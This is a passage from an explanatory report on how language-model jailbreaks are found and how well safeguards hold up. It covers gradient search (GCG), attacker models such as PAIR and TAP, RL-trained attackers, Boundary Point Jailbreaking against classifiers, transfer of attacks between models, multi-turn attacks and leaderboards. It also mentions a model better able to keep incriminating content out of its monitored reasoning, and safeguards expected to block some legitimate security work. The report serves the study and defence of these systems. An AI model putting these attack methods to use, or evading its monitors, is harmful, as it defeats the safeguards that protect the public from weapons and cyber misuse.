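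*Don't Listen To Me* (2024), a study of 92 people, found that participants with no special training could also jailbreak models, although those who rated their own knowledge more highly tended to succeed more often. Novices came up with strategies close to well-known ones, such as presenting a harmful request as a way of keeping people safe. The study dates from a time when the main obstacle was a chatbot that explained its refusals. A classifier usually gives no reasons, which makes the same approach much harder.

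### Gradient search

A computer can do the searching if it has a number to improve. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced GCG, the gibberish-producing method described in the previous section. It looks for a string s that makes this quantity as small as possible:

L(s) = −log p(y | x, s)

Here x is the harmful request, y is an opening phrase that agrees to help, and p is the probability that the model starts its answer with y. Zou and colleagues optimized for the opening phrase because many answers would count as harmful, and a string tuned to produce one exact answer would be no use for other requests.

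There are far too many possible strings to try them all, so the program uses the gradient of L to estimate, for each position in the string, which replacement tokens would lower L the most. It tests a batch of the most promising replacements, keeps the best one and repeats. Computing a gradient means working backwards through the network's calculations, which requires the weights. A company that sells access to a chatbot returns only text, so outsiders can't run this search directly on the chatbot.

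Zou and colleagues also added up L over several requests, so that one string would work on all of them. A string they tuned on 25 requests succeeded on 84% of 100 new requests to the small Llama-2 model and 98% of those to Vicuna, another open-weight model. Both models are weak by current standards. The search is slow. Two years later, Nasr and colleagues found gradient methods "still unreliable", because a small change in wording can have a large and unpredictable effect on what a model does.

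### Models that attack models

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) replaced the gradient with a second language model. In its method, PAIR, an attacker model writes a prompt, the target answers it, and a judge decides whether the answer is harmful. If it isn't, the attacker model uses the answer and the judge's decision to write a new prompt. This is close to what a person does by hand, and it needs only the target's replies. On Vicuna, PAIR used about 10 queries per success, while GCG used roughly 256,000. PAIR also jailbroke GPT-4 on 48% of requests, but it succeeded on only 4% of requests to Llama-2 and none to Claude 2, the most cautious models of the time.

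In TAP, the method from *Tree of Attacks* (2023), the attacker model writes several variations of each prompt. The program drops the weaker ones before going further, so one bad idea doesn't use up the whole search.

These methods still find some jailbreaks in recent models. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) attacked three Claude models using 7,826 harmful requests. TAP succeeded on 8.5% of requests to Opus 4.8, 5.0% to Fable 5 and 8.8% to Fable 5.1. Fixed disguises, such as standard encodings and stock role-play, worked in less than 0.2% of about 47,000 attempts each on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Successful rewriting usually took only one or two rounds, so a longer search added little.

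Feedback didn't always help much. On Fable 5.1, a single persuasive rewording, written before the attacker saw any reply, worked 7.6% of the time, nearly as often as the full tree search. Franco used a newer attacker model for Fable 5.1, so those results aren't strictly comparable with those for the other two. The requests range from poor financial advice to malware, so many successes would be much less serious than help with a weapon.

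An automated search optimizes for its judge's score, which may not reflect real harm. A judge can score an answer as a success because it begins helpfully, even if the rest contains nothing useful. Franco therefore had five other models recheck every apparent success and counted only those that at least four classified as harmful. Only 15.5% of the successes that PAIR's own scorer reported against Opus 4.8 passed this check. A success rate from a single automated judge may be several times too high.

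### Reasoning models as attackers

PAIR and TAP need a program to organise the attack. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, tested whether reasoning models could run an attack without one. They gave four models (DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B) a harmful goal and a set of instructions, then had each hold ten-turn conversations with nine target models. The attackers planned in private, and the targets could see the whole conversation, so an attacker could build up to its request gradually. In PAIR, the target receives each new prompt without the earlier conversation.

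The headline success rate of 97.14% is a share of requests, not of conversations. For 68 of the 70 harmful requests, at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target produced an answer with the highest harm score. Across all four attackers, DeepSeek-V3 gave such an answer to 90% of the requests and Claude 4 Sonnet to 2.86%, or two requests. When Hagendorff and colleagues put the requests to the targets directly, no model gave a top-scoring answer to more than about 4% of them, so the conversations made a large difference.

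The attackers differed just as much. DeepSeek-R1 got a top-scoring answer from at least one target on 90% of requests, but Qwen3 did so on only 13%, partly because it repeatedly included its plans in its messages to the target. Sometimes it abandoned its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak. The attackers were also less inventive than the title suggests, since they mostly used tactics listed in their instructions. Even so, someone with no skill in writing jailbreaks could have run these attacks. Both the attackers and the targets are now more than a year old.

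### Training an attacker

The attacker model in PAIR learns only from its current conversation. With reinforcement learning, researchers reward an attacker model for each success and adjust its weights, so what it learns carries over to the next target. Nasr and colleagues used this method, along with the others, to test 12 published defences. Attack success rates had been near zero in most of the original evaluations, but they rose above 90% for most of the defences when the attacks were adapted to each one. The reinforcement-learning attacker succeeded on every request against Circuit Breakers, a defence that trains a model to resist known jailbreaks. The earlier tests had mostly used fixed lists of old attacks or weak searches, so they gave little evidence of how the defences would perform against an attacker who can adapt.

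A model that attacks other models can be built from one that has safeguards. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) turned an ordinary safety-trained model into an effective attacker, even for goals that were absent from its training.

If a strong target resists almost every attack, the attacker earns no rewards and has nothing to learn from. *Climbing the Hill* (2026), which deals with prompt injection, uses a curriculum to train an attacker that can succeed against a leading model. The attacker also succeeded against models it had never trained against, including GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI has trained an attacker on a much larger scale. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) report in *GPT-Red* that it beat human red-teamers on a set of prompt-injection scenarios.

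### When the only feedback is a block

Attackers can learn very little from the classifiers on leading products. A strong classifier blocks nearly every early attempt, and a blocked prompt returns no score or explanation. PAIR therefore can't use the text of a refusal to revise its next prompt. Attackers also lack the weights they would need for gradient search.

*Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in February 2026, describes an automated method that requires only one piece of information, whether the system flagged an input. The method beat two deployed systems, the Constitutional Classifiers that guarded Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the input classifier that guarded OpenAI's GPT-5. Only one attack had fully succeeded against Anthropic's system in 3,700 hours of previous human red-teaming. Both new jailbreaks were universal, working on questions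 about biological misuse that the search had never used.

The institute graded the answers on specific technical details. Both systems scored zero without the attack. With it, the answers that weren't blocked averaged 25.5% for Claude, or 68% with basic follow-up prompting, and 75.6% for GPT-5. Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) report in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* that the attack cost $330 and took 660,000 queries for Anthropic's system, and cost $210 and took 800,000 queries for OpenAI's.

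Those bills don't cover most of the effort. The method took months to develop, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with the institute's help. The search also targeted only the classifiers. The team got past the models' own refusals, which it describes as much easier, with a simple jailbreak that a person had found.

Their accounts were also exempt from bans, which matters because the search set off a huge number of flags. If half of the 660,000 queries were flagged and the developer closed each account after 100 flags, an attacker would use up 3,300 accounts before the search finished. Without such bans, the search costs only a few hundred dollars.

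UK AISI therefore recommends "batch-level" monitoring, which looks for suspicious patterns across many interactions. It doubts that a better classifier would be enough, because the method is a general way of searching and doesn't rely on one flaw that a developer could patch. As with split tasks, the monitoring would also have to link accounts used by the same attacker. The best chance of catching the attacker is during the search, because the finished jailbreak is designed to avoid flags. Anthropic and OpenAI have both reproduced the attack and developed countermeasures for it.

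### Do jailbreaks transfer between models?

An attacker can avoid being noticed by searching for jailbreaks on a downloaded model, then trying the best ones on a commercial product. This succeeds only if those jailbreaks also work on the product.

Zou and colleagues produced the first striking evidence that strings of text tuned to jailbreak some models can also work on others. They tuned the strings on small open-weight models and tried them on commercial ones, counting a request as a success if any of several strings worked. The strings succeeded on 86.6% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 46.9% to GPT-4, but only 2.1% to Claude 2. They also found that running the search for too long could make a string transfer less well, because it became too closely fitted to the models used to tune it.

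Later tests found less transfer between models. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested optimised strings on 13 open models and found that they transferred inconsistently. Of the GCG strings that worked on Vicuna, only 4% also worked when Chao and colleagues tried them on a later version of GPT-4. For PAIR's readable prompts, the figure was 27%. Chao and colleagues attribute the difference to PAIR's use of ordinary language, which means much the same to any model. A string of gibberish may depend on quirks of the model that produced it.

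Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tried to work out when transfer will happen. They ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open-weight models, collected ten answers to each, and used the average harm score as a measure of the prompt's strength. To compare two models, they gave both the same 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded which 100 other prompts each model represented as most similar to a given one. This gives each model a network of links between prompts, G₁ and G₂, and the similarity of the models is the share of links they have in common:

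m = |G₁ ∩ G₂| / |G₁ ∪ G₂|

Strong jailbreaks were more likely to transfer from one model to another, and strength predicted transfer better when the two models were similar. No pair of very similar models showed weak transfer, although some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer.

They then tested whether similarity between models helps jailbreaks carry over. They trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless questions, and jailbreaks built on the imitator worked better on the original. This fits Zou and colleagues' results, since Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's answers, and attack strings built on Vicuna worked far better on OpenAI's models than on Claude 2. It also means that an attacker can train a stand-in on a company model's answers to harmless questions and use it to build jailbreaks that work better on the company's model.

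Attacks also transfer better from more robust models to less robust ones than the other way around. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) found that prompt injections that worked on GPT-5 also worked on other models 82.5% of the time on average, while those that worked on the less robust DeepSeek-R1 transferred only 39.1% of the time. The attacks that beat the strongest model were roughly a subset of those that beat the weaker ones. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) found the same pattern in a competition, and found that models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses.

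Those two studies are about prompt injection, but there is similar evidence for jailbreaks. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) reports that attacks from an open model with 70 billion parameters had a 92% success rate on one with 8 billion. It also reports high transfer rates from an open model to leading closed ones, which is the harder direction. Transfer in that direction can also fail. In a prompt injection competition in late 2025, 95 attacks that succeeded on the open-weight model Qwen failed on every closed model in the contest.

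Attackers would most like to develop jailbreaks on a weak, private model and use them on a strong commercial one, but jailbreaks transfer less reliably in that direction. Companies that run weaker models have more reason to worry, since a jailbreak that works on a leading product may well work on theirs too.

### Forums, competitions and bounties

People also find jailbreaks by reading about ones that others have found. The people Inie and colleagues interviewed swapped prompts on Twitter, Reddit, Discord and Slack, and attacks appeared within hours of a major release. A few enthusiasts kept collections that the developers used. One interviewee compared the exchange to improvised theatre, with people repeatedly reworking the same idea.

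Developers also learn what to fix from published jailbreaks, so individual prompts often stop working quickly. When Chao and colleagues tested ten of the most popular prompts from a public jailbreak site, the prompts worked 56% of the time on Vicuna, 3% on GPT-4 and never on Claude. Attackers probably get more lasting value from a forum's ideas, which people can adapt, than from the exact wording of its prompts.

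Competitions offer people prizes for finding attacks, and the organisers collect the results. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition that produced the 95 attacks on Qwen. The competition offered $40,000 in prizes, and its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. They succeeded 8,648 times, or roughly once in every 31 tries. The success rate stayed about the same throughout, so the participants weren't running out of attacks. A few skilled people had a disproportionate effect on the results. The organisers gave each AI company the attacks on its own models and gave the full set to the British and American government institutes. Some attacks may have appeared to transfer because participants saw them work on one model and adapted them for another.

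In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders to report flaws. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version of its classifiers, according to its 2025 paper on the system. They ranged from newcomers to full-time bounty hunters, and most had jailbroken models before. The top reward was $15,000, for a universal jailbreak.

Expert attackers seem to find jailbreaks that standard automated tests miss. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) collected 28 jailbreaks from Anthropic's bounty programme, the British and American institutes and academic papers. Most came from experienced red-teamers, and 19 used ciphers. Franco's standard ciphers and encodings almost never worked, so the experts' ciphers probably worked because they were new or were combined with other tricks.

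### Access, cost and noise

The table compares the methods by what the attacker has to see, what the search costs, and how many refusals, flags or strange queries the target's developer could notice. The costs come from different years and targets, so they give only a rough idea of scale.

| Method | What the attacker needs to see | Cost | Noise for the target's developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching by hand | Replies | Often minutes to hours of a person's time; far more against strong classifiers | Varies with the number of attempts |
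| Gradient search (GCG) | The model's weights | About 256,000 queries per request | None if the attacker runs the model |
| PAIR and TAP | Replies | Often dozens of queries per success for PAIR against early models | Moderate: many similar requests |
| Reasoning model in conversation | Replies | A conversation of about ten turns | Low for each conversation |
| Trained attacker | Replies and a measure of success | Expensive training, then cheap reuse | High if it trains on the live product |
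| Boundary Point Jailbreaking | Only whether the system flagged an input | $210–330 in fees, plus months of research | Very high during the search |
| Transfer | Nothing until the final attempt | The cost of searching on another model | Very low |

People still clearly outperformed automated search in 2025. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, Nasr and colleagues' search program succeeded 69% of the time, while human participants succeeded every time. The comparison favours the humans, because more than 500 took part and only one had to succeed. OpenAI's trained attacker has since outperformed human red-teamers on one set of prompt injections, though Wallace and colleagues note that people may still think of scenarios and types of attack that it would not.

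Attackers can also combine the methods. UK AISI's team used a human-made jailbreak on the model and an automated search on the classifier. An attacker trying to avoid a ban could use an open-weight model for the part of a search that would trigger many flags, then send only the most promising prompts to the commercial product. Monitoring for large numbers of flags would probably miss this, but the attacker's main difficulty would be finding an attack that transfers to the product.

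## How well do current safeguards hold up?

How well safeguards hold up depends mostly on which company built the model and what the attacker asks about. In July 2026, testers combined well-known tricks into 1,500 attacks and found no universal jailbreak for the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but hundreds of the same attacks worked on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5. Nobody has shown that any model can withstand every skilled and persistent attacker. Published success rates are hard to compare because testers count different things.

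### Who grades the answers, and who attacks

A large test produces too many answers for people to read, so testers usually have a language model grade them. A lenient grader inflates the measured success rate, as Franco found when rechecking PAIR's apparent successes.

A strict grader makes the opposite mistake, missing real jailbreaks. The July test comes from *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a report by the research nonprofit FAR.AI. Its grader counted an answer as a success only if it complied, stayed on topic and contained at least half of the harmful details on a list made for that request. Members of FAR.AI's red team then labelled 600 attempts by hand. The grader had counted 2.3% of the failed attempts as successes and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks, so its totals are probably too low. Neither the grader nor the labellers, who weren't chemists or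 biologists, checked whether the harmful answers were correct.

Results also depend on whether the attacker can adapt. Testing every model on the same fixed set of attacks gives a fair and inexpensive comparison. But developers can train against a fixed set, and Nasr and colleagues showed that attackers who adapt do far better. A good score on a fixed test therefore shows that a model resists attackers who make the least effort, but it is little evidence that the model resists others.

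### One attempt or fifty

Suppose each attempt has the same chance p of working, and attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of k attempts works is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The company Gray Swan runs public jailbreaking competitions and tests new models with private sets of attacks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single attempt succeeds. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, it was 1.4% on requests for help with chemical weapons. At that rate, someone who made 50 independent attempts would have a 51% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.986⁵⁰). At the 5.7% that Gray Swan measured for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, the chance would be 95%.

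Real attempts aren't independent, and very different situations can produce the same average. A rate of 1.4% could mean that every request has a 1.4% chance of getting through on each attempt, or that 2% of requests get through 70% of the time and the rest never do. After 50 attempts at each request, the attacker would have answers to about half of the requests in the first case and only 2% in the second. If a tester publishes only the average, readers can't tell which case applies.

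Attackers also differ in how often they succeed. In a Gray Swan challenge in November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models, and 2.8% of the messages got past a model's safeguards. Only 1,179 people, roughly a quarter, succeeded at all, though the average participant sent about 1,260 messages. If every message had an independent 2.8% chance, anyone who sent 200 would be almost certain to succeed at least once. Some of those who failed may have sent only a few messages, but those who succeeded did so 133 times on average, which suggests that people who found a working method kept using it.

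Hughes, Price and colleagues measured the effect of repetition in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024). Their program sent the same request up to 10,000 times with random changes, such as shuffled letters and odd capitals. It got harmful answers to 89% of requests to GPT-4o and 78% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The success rate kept rising with more attempts, but more slowly than the formula predicts if p were the same for every request, as one would expect if the easy requests succeed early and the hard ones remain. Both models are now two years old, and a developer that watches for repeated failed attempts would notice thousands of near-identical requests.

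The formula can also underestimate the risk of a successful attack, because a person who learns from each refusal has a better chance on the fiftieth attempt than on the first.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-documented attempt to stop universal jailbreaks. The "constitution" is a plain-language list of the kinds of content the system should allow or block. It might allow questions about common household chemicals and block instructions for making a nerve agent. A language model uses the list to write large numbers of harmful and harmless conversations. Anthropic translates some of them, rewrites others in the style of known jailbreaks, and trains two classifiers on the resulting conversations. One checks the user's prompt, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it, so it can stop an answer halfway through. If a new threat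 appears, Anthropic can edit the list and generate new training data.

In its 2025 paper on the system, Anthropic tested a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts. The classifiers reduced the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised the share of ordinary conversations that Claude refused by 0.38 percentage points, an increase that was not statistically significant, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

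Those 10,000 prompts were a fixed set, so Anthropic also invited the public to attack the system for a week in February 2025. Participants had to get the system to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Four got answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. In an earlier bounty programme, people had spent over 3,000 hours on a prototype without finding a universal jailbreak, but that prototype refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run. Fixing those problems probably made the system somewhat easier to jailbreak.

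The first version judged questions and answers separately, so an attacker could ask the model to refer to dangerous chemicals by innocent code names, and the answer would look harmless on its own. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes the 2026 version, which judges the answer together with the conversation that led to it, but only for exchanges flagged by a first stage that uses little compute. Anthropic reports that this version needs a fortieth of the compute required to run the full classifier on every exchange, and that it refuses 0.05% of production traffic. In 1,700 hours of red-teaming, no attack got the model to answer all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would.

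These results are good evidence that classifiers can make universal jailbreaks rare and laborious to find by hand. They are weaker evidence that classifiers hold up against automated search, since Boundary Point Jailbreaking got past the classifiers on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### The FAR.AI leaderboard

A developer's own tests usually compare a new model with its predecessor, so they don't show how it ranks against competitors' models. Timm and colleagues ran the same attacks on several companies' models through commercial APIs, with whatever safeguards the APIs included.

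Timm and colleagues began with 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from published papers, code repositories and forums. Of these, 23 carry the harmful request, for example as a missing passage for the model to fill in. The others add elements such as a persona, a false claim of authority, an encoding or a scripted follow-up message. The blocks can be combined in over a hundred million ways. The team drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500.

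Timm and colleagues first tested each combination on eight requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. If it worked on at least half of the requests in a domain, they tested it on a larger set and finally on all 72 requests for that domain. They called it universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of those. This is a demanding standard, because an attack that worked on half of the explosives requests would not qualify.

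| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 chosen by an expert | Average spending per jailbreak found | Estimated cost of finding one in a given domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | $102–206, with none found for biology |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | $307–581, with none found for biology |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found | Over $14,000 if one exists |
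| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found | Over $14,000 if one exists |

The weaker models had little protection against an experienced attacker. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6% of the random ones. The expert's attacks did well in the same domains as the random attacks and didn't reveal a new kind of weakness, so a developer could have found most of these problems with an inexpensive automated search.

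FAR.AI's headline price of $58 for jailbreaking Grok is the amount spent on random search divided by the number of jailbreaks found. This average can mislead because an attacker needs only one jailbreak, and many of those found were variations on the same idea. The report's other estimate accounts for this and for the cost of checking that an attack is reliable. The two methods rank the models in the same order but can give different results for individual domains. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives $24 as the cost of breaking Grok's cyber safeguards, the lowest of any domain. The second method gives $206, the highest of any domain in which Grok failed. The announcement also describes a $58 attack that drew harmful information from Grok in every domain, although the technical report found no universal jailbreak for biology on that model.

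The $14,000 for the two strongest models is a statistical lower bound. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in a thousand do, because 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05. The $14,000 comes from combining that limit with the cost of each query. It therefore applies only to an attacker who keeps drawing random combinations from FAR.AI's toolkit. Another search method, such as Boundary Point Jailbreaking, could cost less or more.

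Another problem is that the strict grader missed a third of the real biology jailbreaks in the hand-labelled sample. If it missed a third of every attack's successes, an attack that worked every time would score only 67% and fall short of the 75% bar. The misses can't be that evenly spread, because ten attacks cleared the bar for biology on the older Grok 4.3. Still, the lack of biological jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. This doubt hardly affects the results for Anthropic and OpenAI, because the labellers examined 100 random attempts on each of two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and found no jailbreaks after a second review.

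Timm and colleagues also note that they used only fixed attacks in a chat format and gave the models no tools. They didn't measure how much an answer would help a real attacker, but they argue that doing so wouldn't change the ranking, because the gap between the models is so large and strong models seem to lose little ability under a jailbreak. The outside experts sometimes disagreed about whether a chemistry or explosives request was clearly harmful, because legitimate work in those fields uses many of the same materials and methods.

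### A minimum standard

FAR.AI published the leaderboard with a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets the standard if no known or easily discovered version of these attacks can reliably elicit practical help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. The standard is designed only to identify models that are vulnerable to attacks competitors already stop. A model that passes may still be insecure, because the standard leaves out adaptive attacks and many kinds of harm.

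The recommended defences are to filter inputs and outputs separately, monitor the model's activations and written reasoning, train it to put the developer's instructions above the user's, and test combinations of attacks as well as single ones. These resemble the layers that OpenAI and Anthropic use. Timm and colleagues attribute the two strongest results to more than a year of work on such layers. This is plausible, but the test didn't examine the products' internals, so it can't show which layer stopped which attack.

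Monitoring a model's written reasoning may also become less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra has more control over its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. OpenAI found this mainly in tests where it told the model to evade monitoring. A jailbreak could include a similar instruction, so developers who rely heavily on this monitoring would need to check that it still works on each new model.

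The case for a shared minimum standard for safeguards is that attackers can choose which model to attack. Someone whom Claude refuses can try Grok, or an open-weight model such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on which FAR.AI reported attack success rates of 98–100% in *Security Stress Test* (2026). FAR.AI concludes that the capable model with the weakest safeguards determines how well everyone is protected. This is true for information that any strong model can supply, but less so for abilities that only the leading models have, such as finding unknown flaws in well-defended software. For those abilities, a strong safeguard on one model does limit what attackers can do.

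### Attacks over several messages

Cisco, which sells AI security products, compared single-prompt and multi-turn attacks on 15 closed models (Conley and Chang, 2026, *Proprietary Problems*). It used about 30,000 single prompts and 7,000 multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker could adapt to the model's replies over a conversation.

Several models that resisted most single-prompt attacks were much more vulnerable to attacks spread over a conversation. The attack success rate rose from 2.7% to 24.7% for GPT-5.4, from 2.2% to 11.2% for Claude Opus 4.5, and from 18.1% to 73.4% for Gemini 3 Pro. Across all 15 models, gradual escalation succeeded in 20% of attempts and role-play in 30%. Turning on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast cut its multi-turn rate from 88.3% to 43.5%. A company building on that model could therefore roughly double the success rate of these attacks by turning reasoning off for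 speed.

Amazon's models, by contrast, resisted multi-turn attacks better than single prompts. About 34% of single prompts succeeded against Nova 2 Lite, but only 7.9% of multi-turn attacks did, the lowest rate of any model. Extra messages shouldn't make an attacker's job harder, so the two tests must differ in more than length. They use different attack templates and sort their content into different categories. A change in a model's score between the tests therefore reflects both the longer conversation and the different material.

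The multi-turn test has about 470 attacks per model, which gives a margin of error of around three percentage points for the safer models. Six models scored between 11% and 14%, too close together to rank. The large gaps, such as the one between Gemini 3 Pro and the Claude models, are much larger than that margin. Conley and Chang tested the models without the system prompts and content filters that a finished product may have, so their rates don't show how often the same attacks would work on a chatbot that people use.

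### The newest models

Most of the models in these comparisons already have successors. OpenAI found that, on its own set of cyber jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Even so, FAR.AI's cyber tests had found no universal jailbreak for Sol, probably because its other safeguards blocked many of the requests that the model itself didn't refuse, though the two sets of attacks also differ.

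Gray Swan's figures for late 2026 show low but nonzero success rates for attacks. In a single attempt, attacks seeking help with biological weapons succeeded 2.9% of the time on GPT-6.2 Astra, 3.3% on the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol and 6.2% on Gemini 4 Neon. In the November challenge, 0.3% of messages succeeded against GPT-6.1 Terra, the hardest model to break, and 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the easiest.

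A newer model can also lose protections that earlier ones had. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version that rarely refused requests for help evading screening when its separate biology classifiers were turned off. Earlier OpenAI models had refused under the same conditions. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused all such requests. With full production safeguards on, every version refused throughout, so testing only the complete product would have missed the fault.

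### Why rankings disagree

Like FAR.AI, F5 (2026), which sells security services, ranked Claude Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last among the models it compared in August. The two tests differ, so their agreement makes it less likely that either result comes from one team's choice of attacks.

Much of the disagreement among other results comes from differences in what the requests were about. Davies reported that jailbreaking a model took about five hours for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm, because companies had put far more work into preventing biological misuse. A model can therefore look very secure in its developer's safety report and still produce offensive text for users. In Cisco's single-message test, success rates were highest for hate speech, profanity and specialised advice, while FAR.AI used requests about weapons and hacking.

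Tests also differ in what they count. FAR.AI's test found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5, yet Franco's tree search got harmful answers to 5% of requests. Both results can be true, because scattered successes across thousands of varied requests don't add up to one reusable attack. A success rate also counts dangerous and trivial answers equally. To address this, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed a shared scale that would rate each jailbreak by how much ability it gives an attacker, how widely it works and how easy it is to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*).

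Covert tests by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, seem to contradict the leaderboard most sharply. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) reports that investigators got a workable attack plan from each of the four products in under 12 hours. Two plans were for bombs meant to cause mass casualties, and two were for attacks on the electrical grid. GAO tested in the spring, before Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came out, and it needed only one plan from each product. A patient person can get such a plan by using several narrow jailbreaks, which FAR.AI's method would never pick up. GAO's test is the more realistic of the two for a single attack by one person.

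Tests even differ in what they test. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that tests closed models through their developers' own services but runs open-weight models locally without any classifiers. This reflects what a motivated attacker would face, but it means that a low score for an open-weight model doesn't show that its refusal training is worse. MLCommons, an industry group that publishes benchmarks, graded 39 systems in an early version of its jailbreak test, and none earned a security grade above "Good". It withheld the systems' names, so a buyer can't use the results to choose between them.

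### What protection costs other users

A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on any test of jailbreaks. Artificial Analysis's index therefore combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of similar harmless requests that it answers, and gives more weight to the refusals. How much more is a value judgement, and a hospital could reasonably choose a different weight from a games company. The index leaves out the hardest cases, because it covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use.

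Even a low rate of false alarms affects many people. A classifier that blocks 0.05% of harmless conversations blocks 500 in every million. If one conversation in 10,000 is an attack and the classifier catches 95% of attacks, it would stop 95 attacks per million conversations along with the 500 harmless ones, so about five of every six blocked conversations would be harmless. Developers therefore have good reason to look for a pattern of blocks before they close an account, though this also lets an occasional attacker make some failed attempts without losing the account.

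Better safeguards can stop more harmful requests while blocking fewer harmless ones. Anthropic's second set of classifiers was harder to beat than the first and less likely to interrupt ordinary users, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones. Cybersecurity is harder because a defender and a criminal may need the same help. Two days before Astra's release, OpenAI warned that the model's safeguards would at first interfere with users more than the company ultimately wanted, and might slow or stop legitimate security work and some long tasks unrelated to security. It limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers and planned to admit more defenders later.

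## What do outside experts test before a model is released?

Before releasing a new model, the leading developers give outsiders access to it for a few days or weeks and ask them to look for dangers, including jailbreaks. Outsiders may know things that a developer's staff don't, such as how a laboratory grows a virus, and they have less reason to hope that the safeguards work. If they find a weakness, the developer can try to fix it before release.

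Testing by outside experts became well known with GPT-4. Between finishing the model's training in August 2022 and releasing it in March 2023, OpenAI asked more than 50 outside experts to try to make it behave harmfully. They worked in fields such as cybersecurity, biological risk and international security, where it takes an expert to tell whether an answer is dangerous. OpenAI used their findings to improve the model, for example by collecting more training data on refusing requests to make dangerous chemicals. These experts mostly tested the model's own refusals. Later testers also have to get past classifiers and monitors, so they need more time and information.

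### Who gets access, and to what

OpenAI mostly invites organisations that have tested its earlier models. These testers already know its policies and safeguards, and they improve their attacks from one launch to the next. But a team that keeps attacking the same system may keep trying the same kinds of attack, which is a good reason to invite several teams.

Some of these outside experts measure what a model can do, preferably with its safeguards off. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a test in which both OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network that had no deliberately planted weakness. The result shows how much a criminal could gain from a complete jailbreak of either model, but not how hard it would be to find one. To measure that, testers have to attack the safeguards.

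SecureBio, which studies how AI could help people misuse biology, did some of both when it tested GPT-6.2 Astra. On October 26, 2026, it received several variants of the model. Some had all the safeguards of the finished product, one had its biology classifiers switched off, and a "railfree" variant had neither the classifiers nor the model's own biological safeguards. A tester can give each variant the same request to see which layer of safeguards stops it.

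SecureBio sent OpenAI its preliminary findings four days later. The main finding was the fault described in the previous section, that the variant without classifiers refused only 2.1% of requests for help evading the checks that DNA-synthesis companies run on their orders. Sometimes the variant swapped the dangerous sequence for a harmless one and kept helping, which SecureBio considered inadequate because the same advice could work on the dangerous sequence. SecureBio argued that the model's own refusals matter even in a product with working classifiers, because a jailbreak might bypass the classifiers and a developer might switch them off for trusted users. OpenAI supplied a corrected variant on November 6. SecureBio retested it and delivered its final report on November 13, and OpenAI released the model on November 17.

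OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance out of the model, but SecureBio chose its own methods. SecureBio also published its own report and compared its work with AEF-1, a standard for independent assessments of AI. Many tests are described publicly in much less detail, often in just a paragraph or two of the developer's system card.

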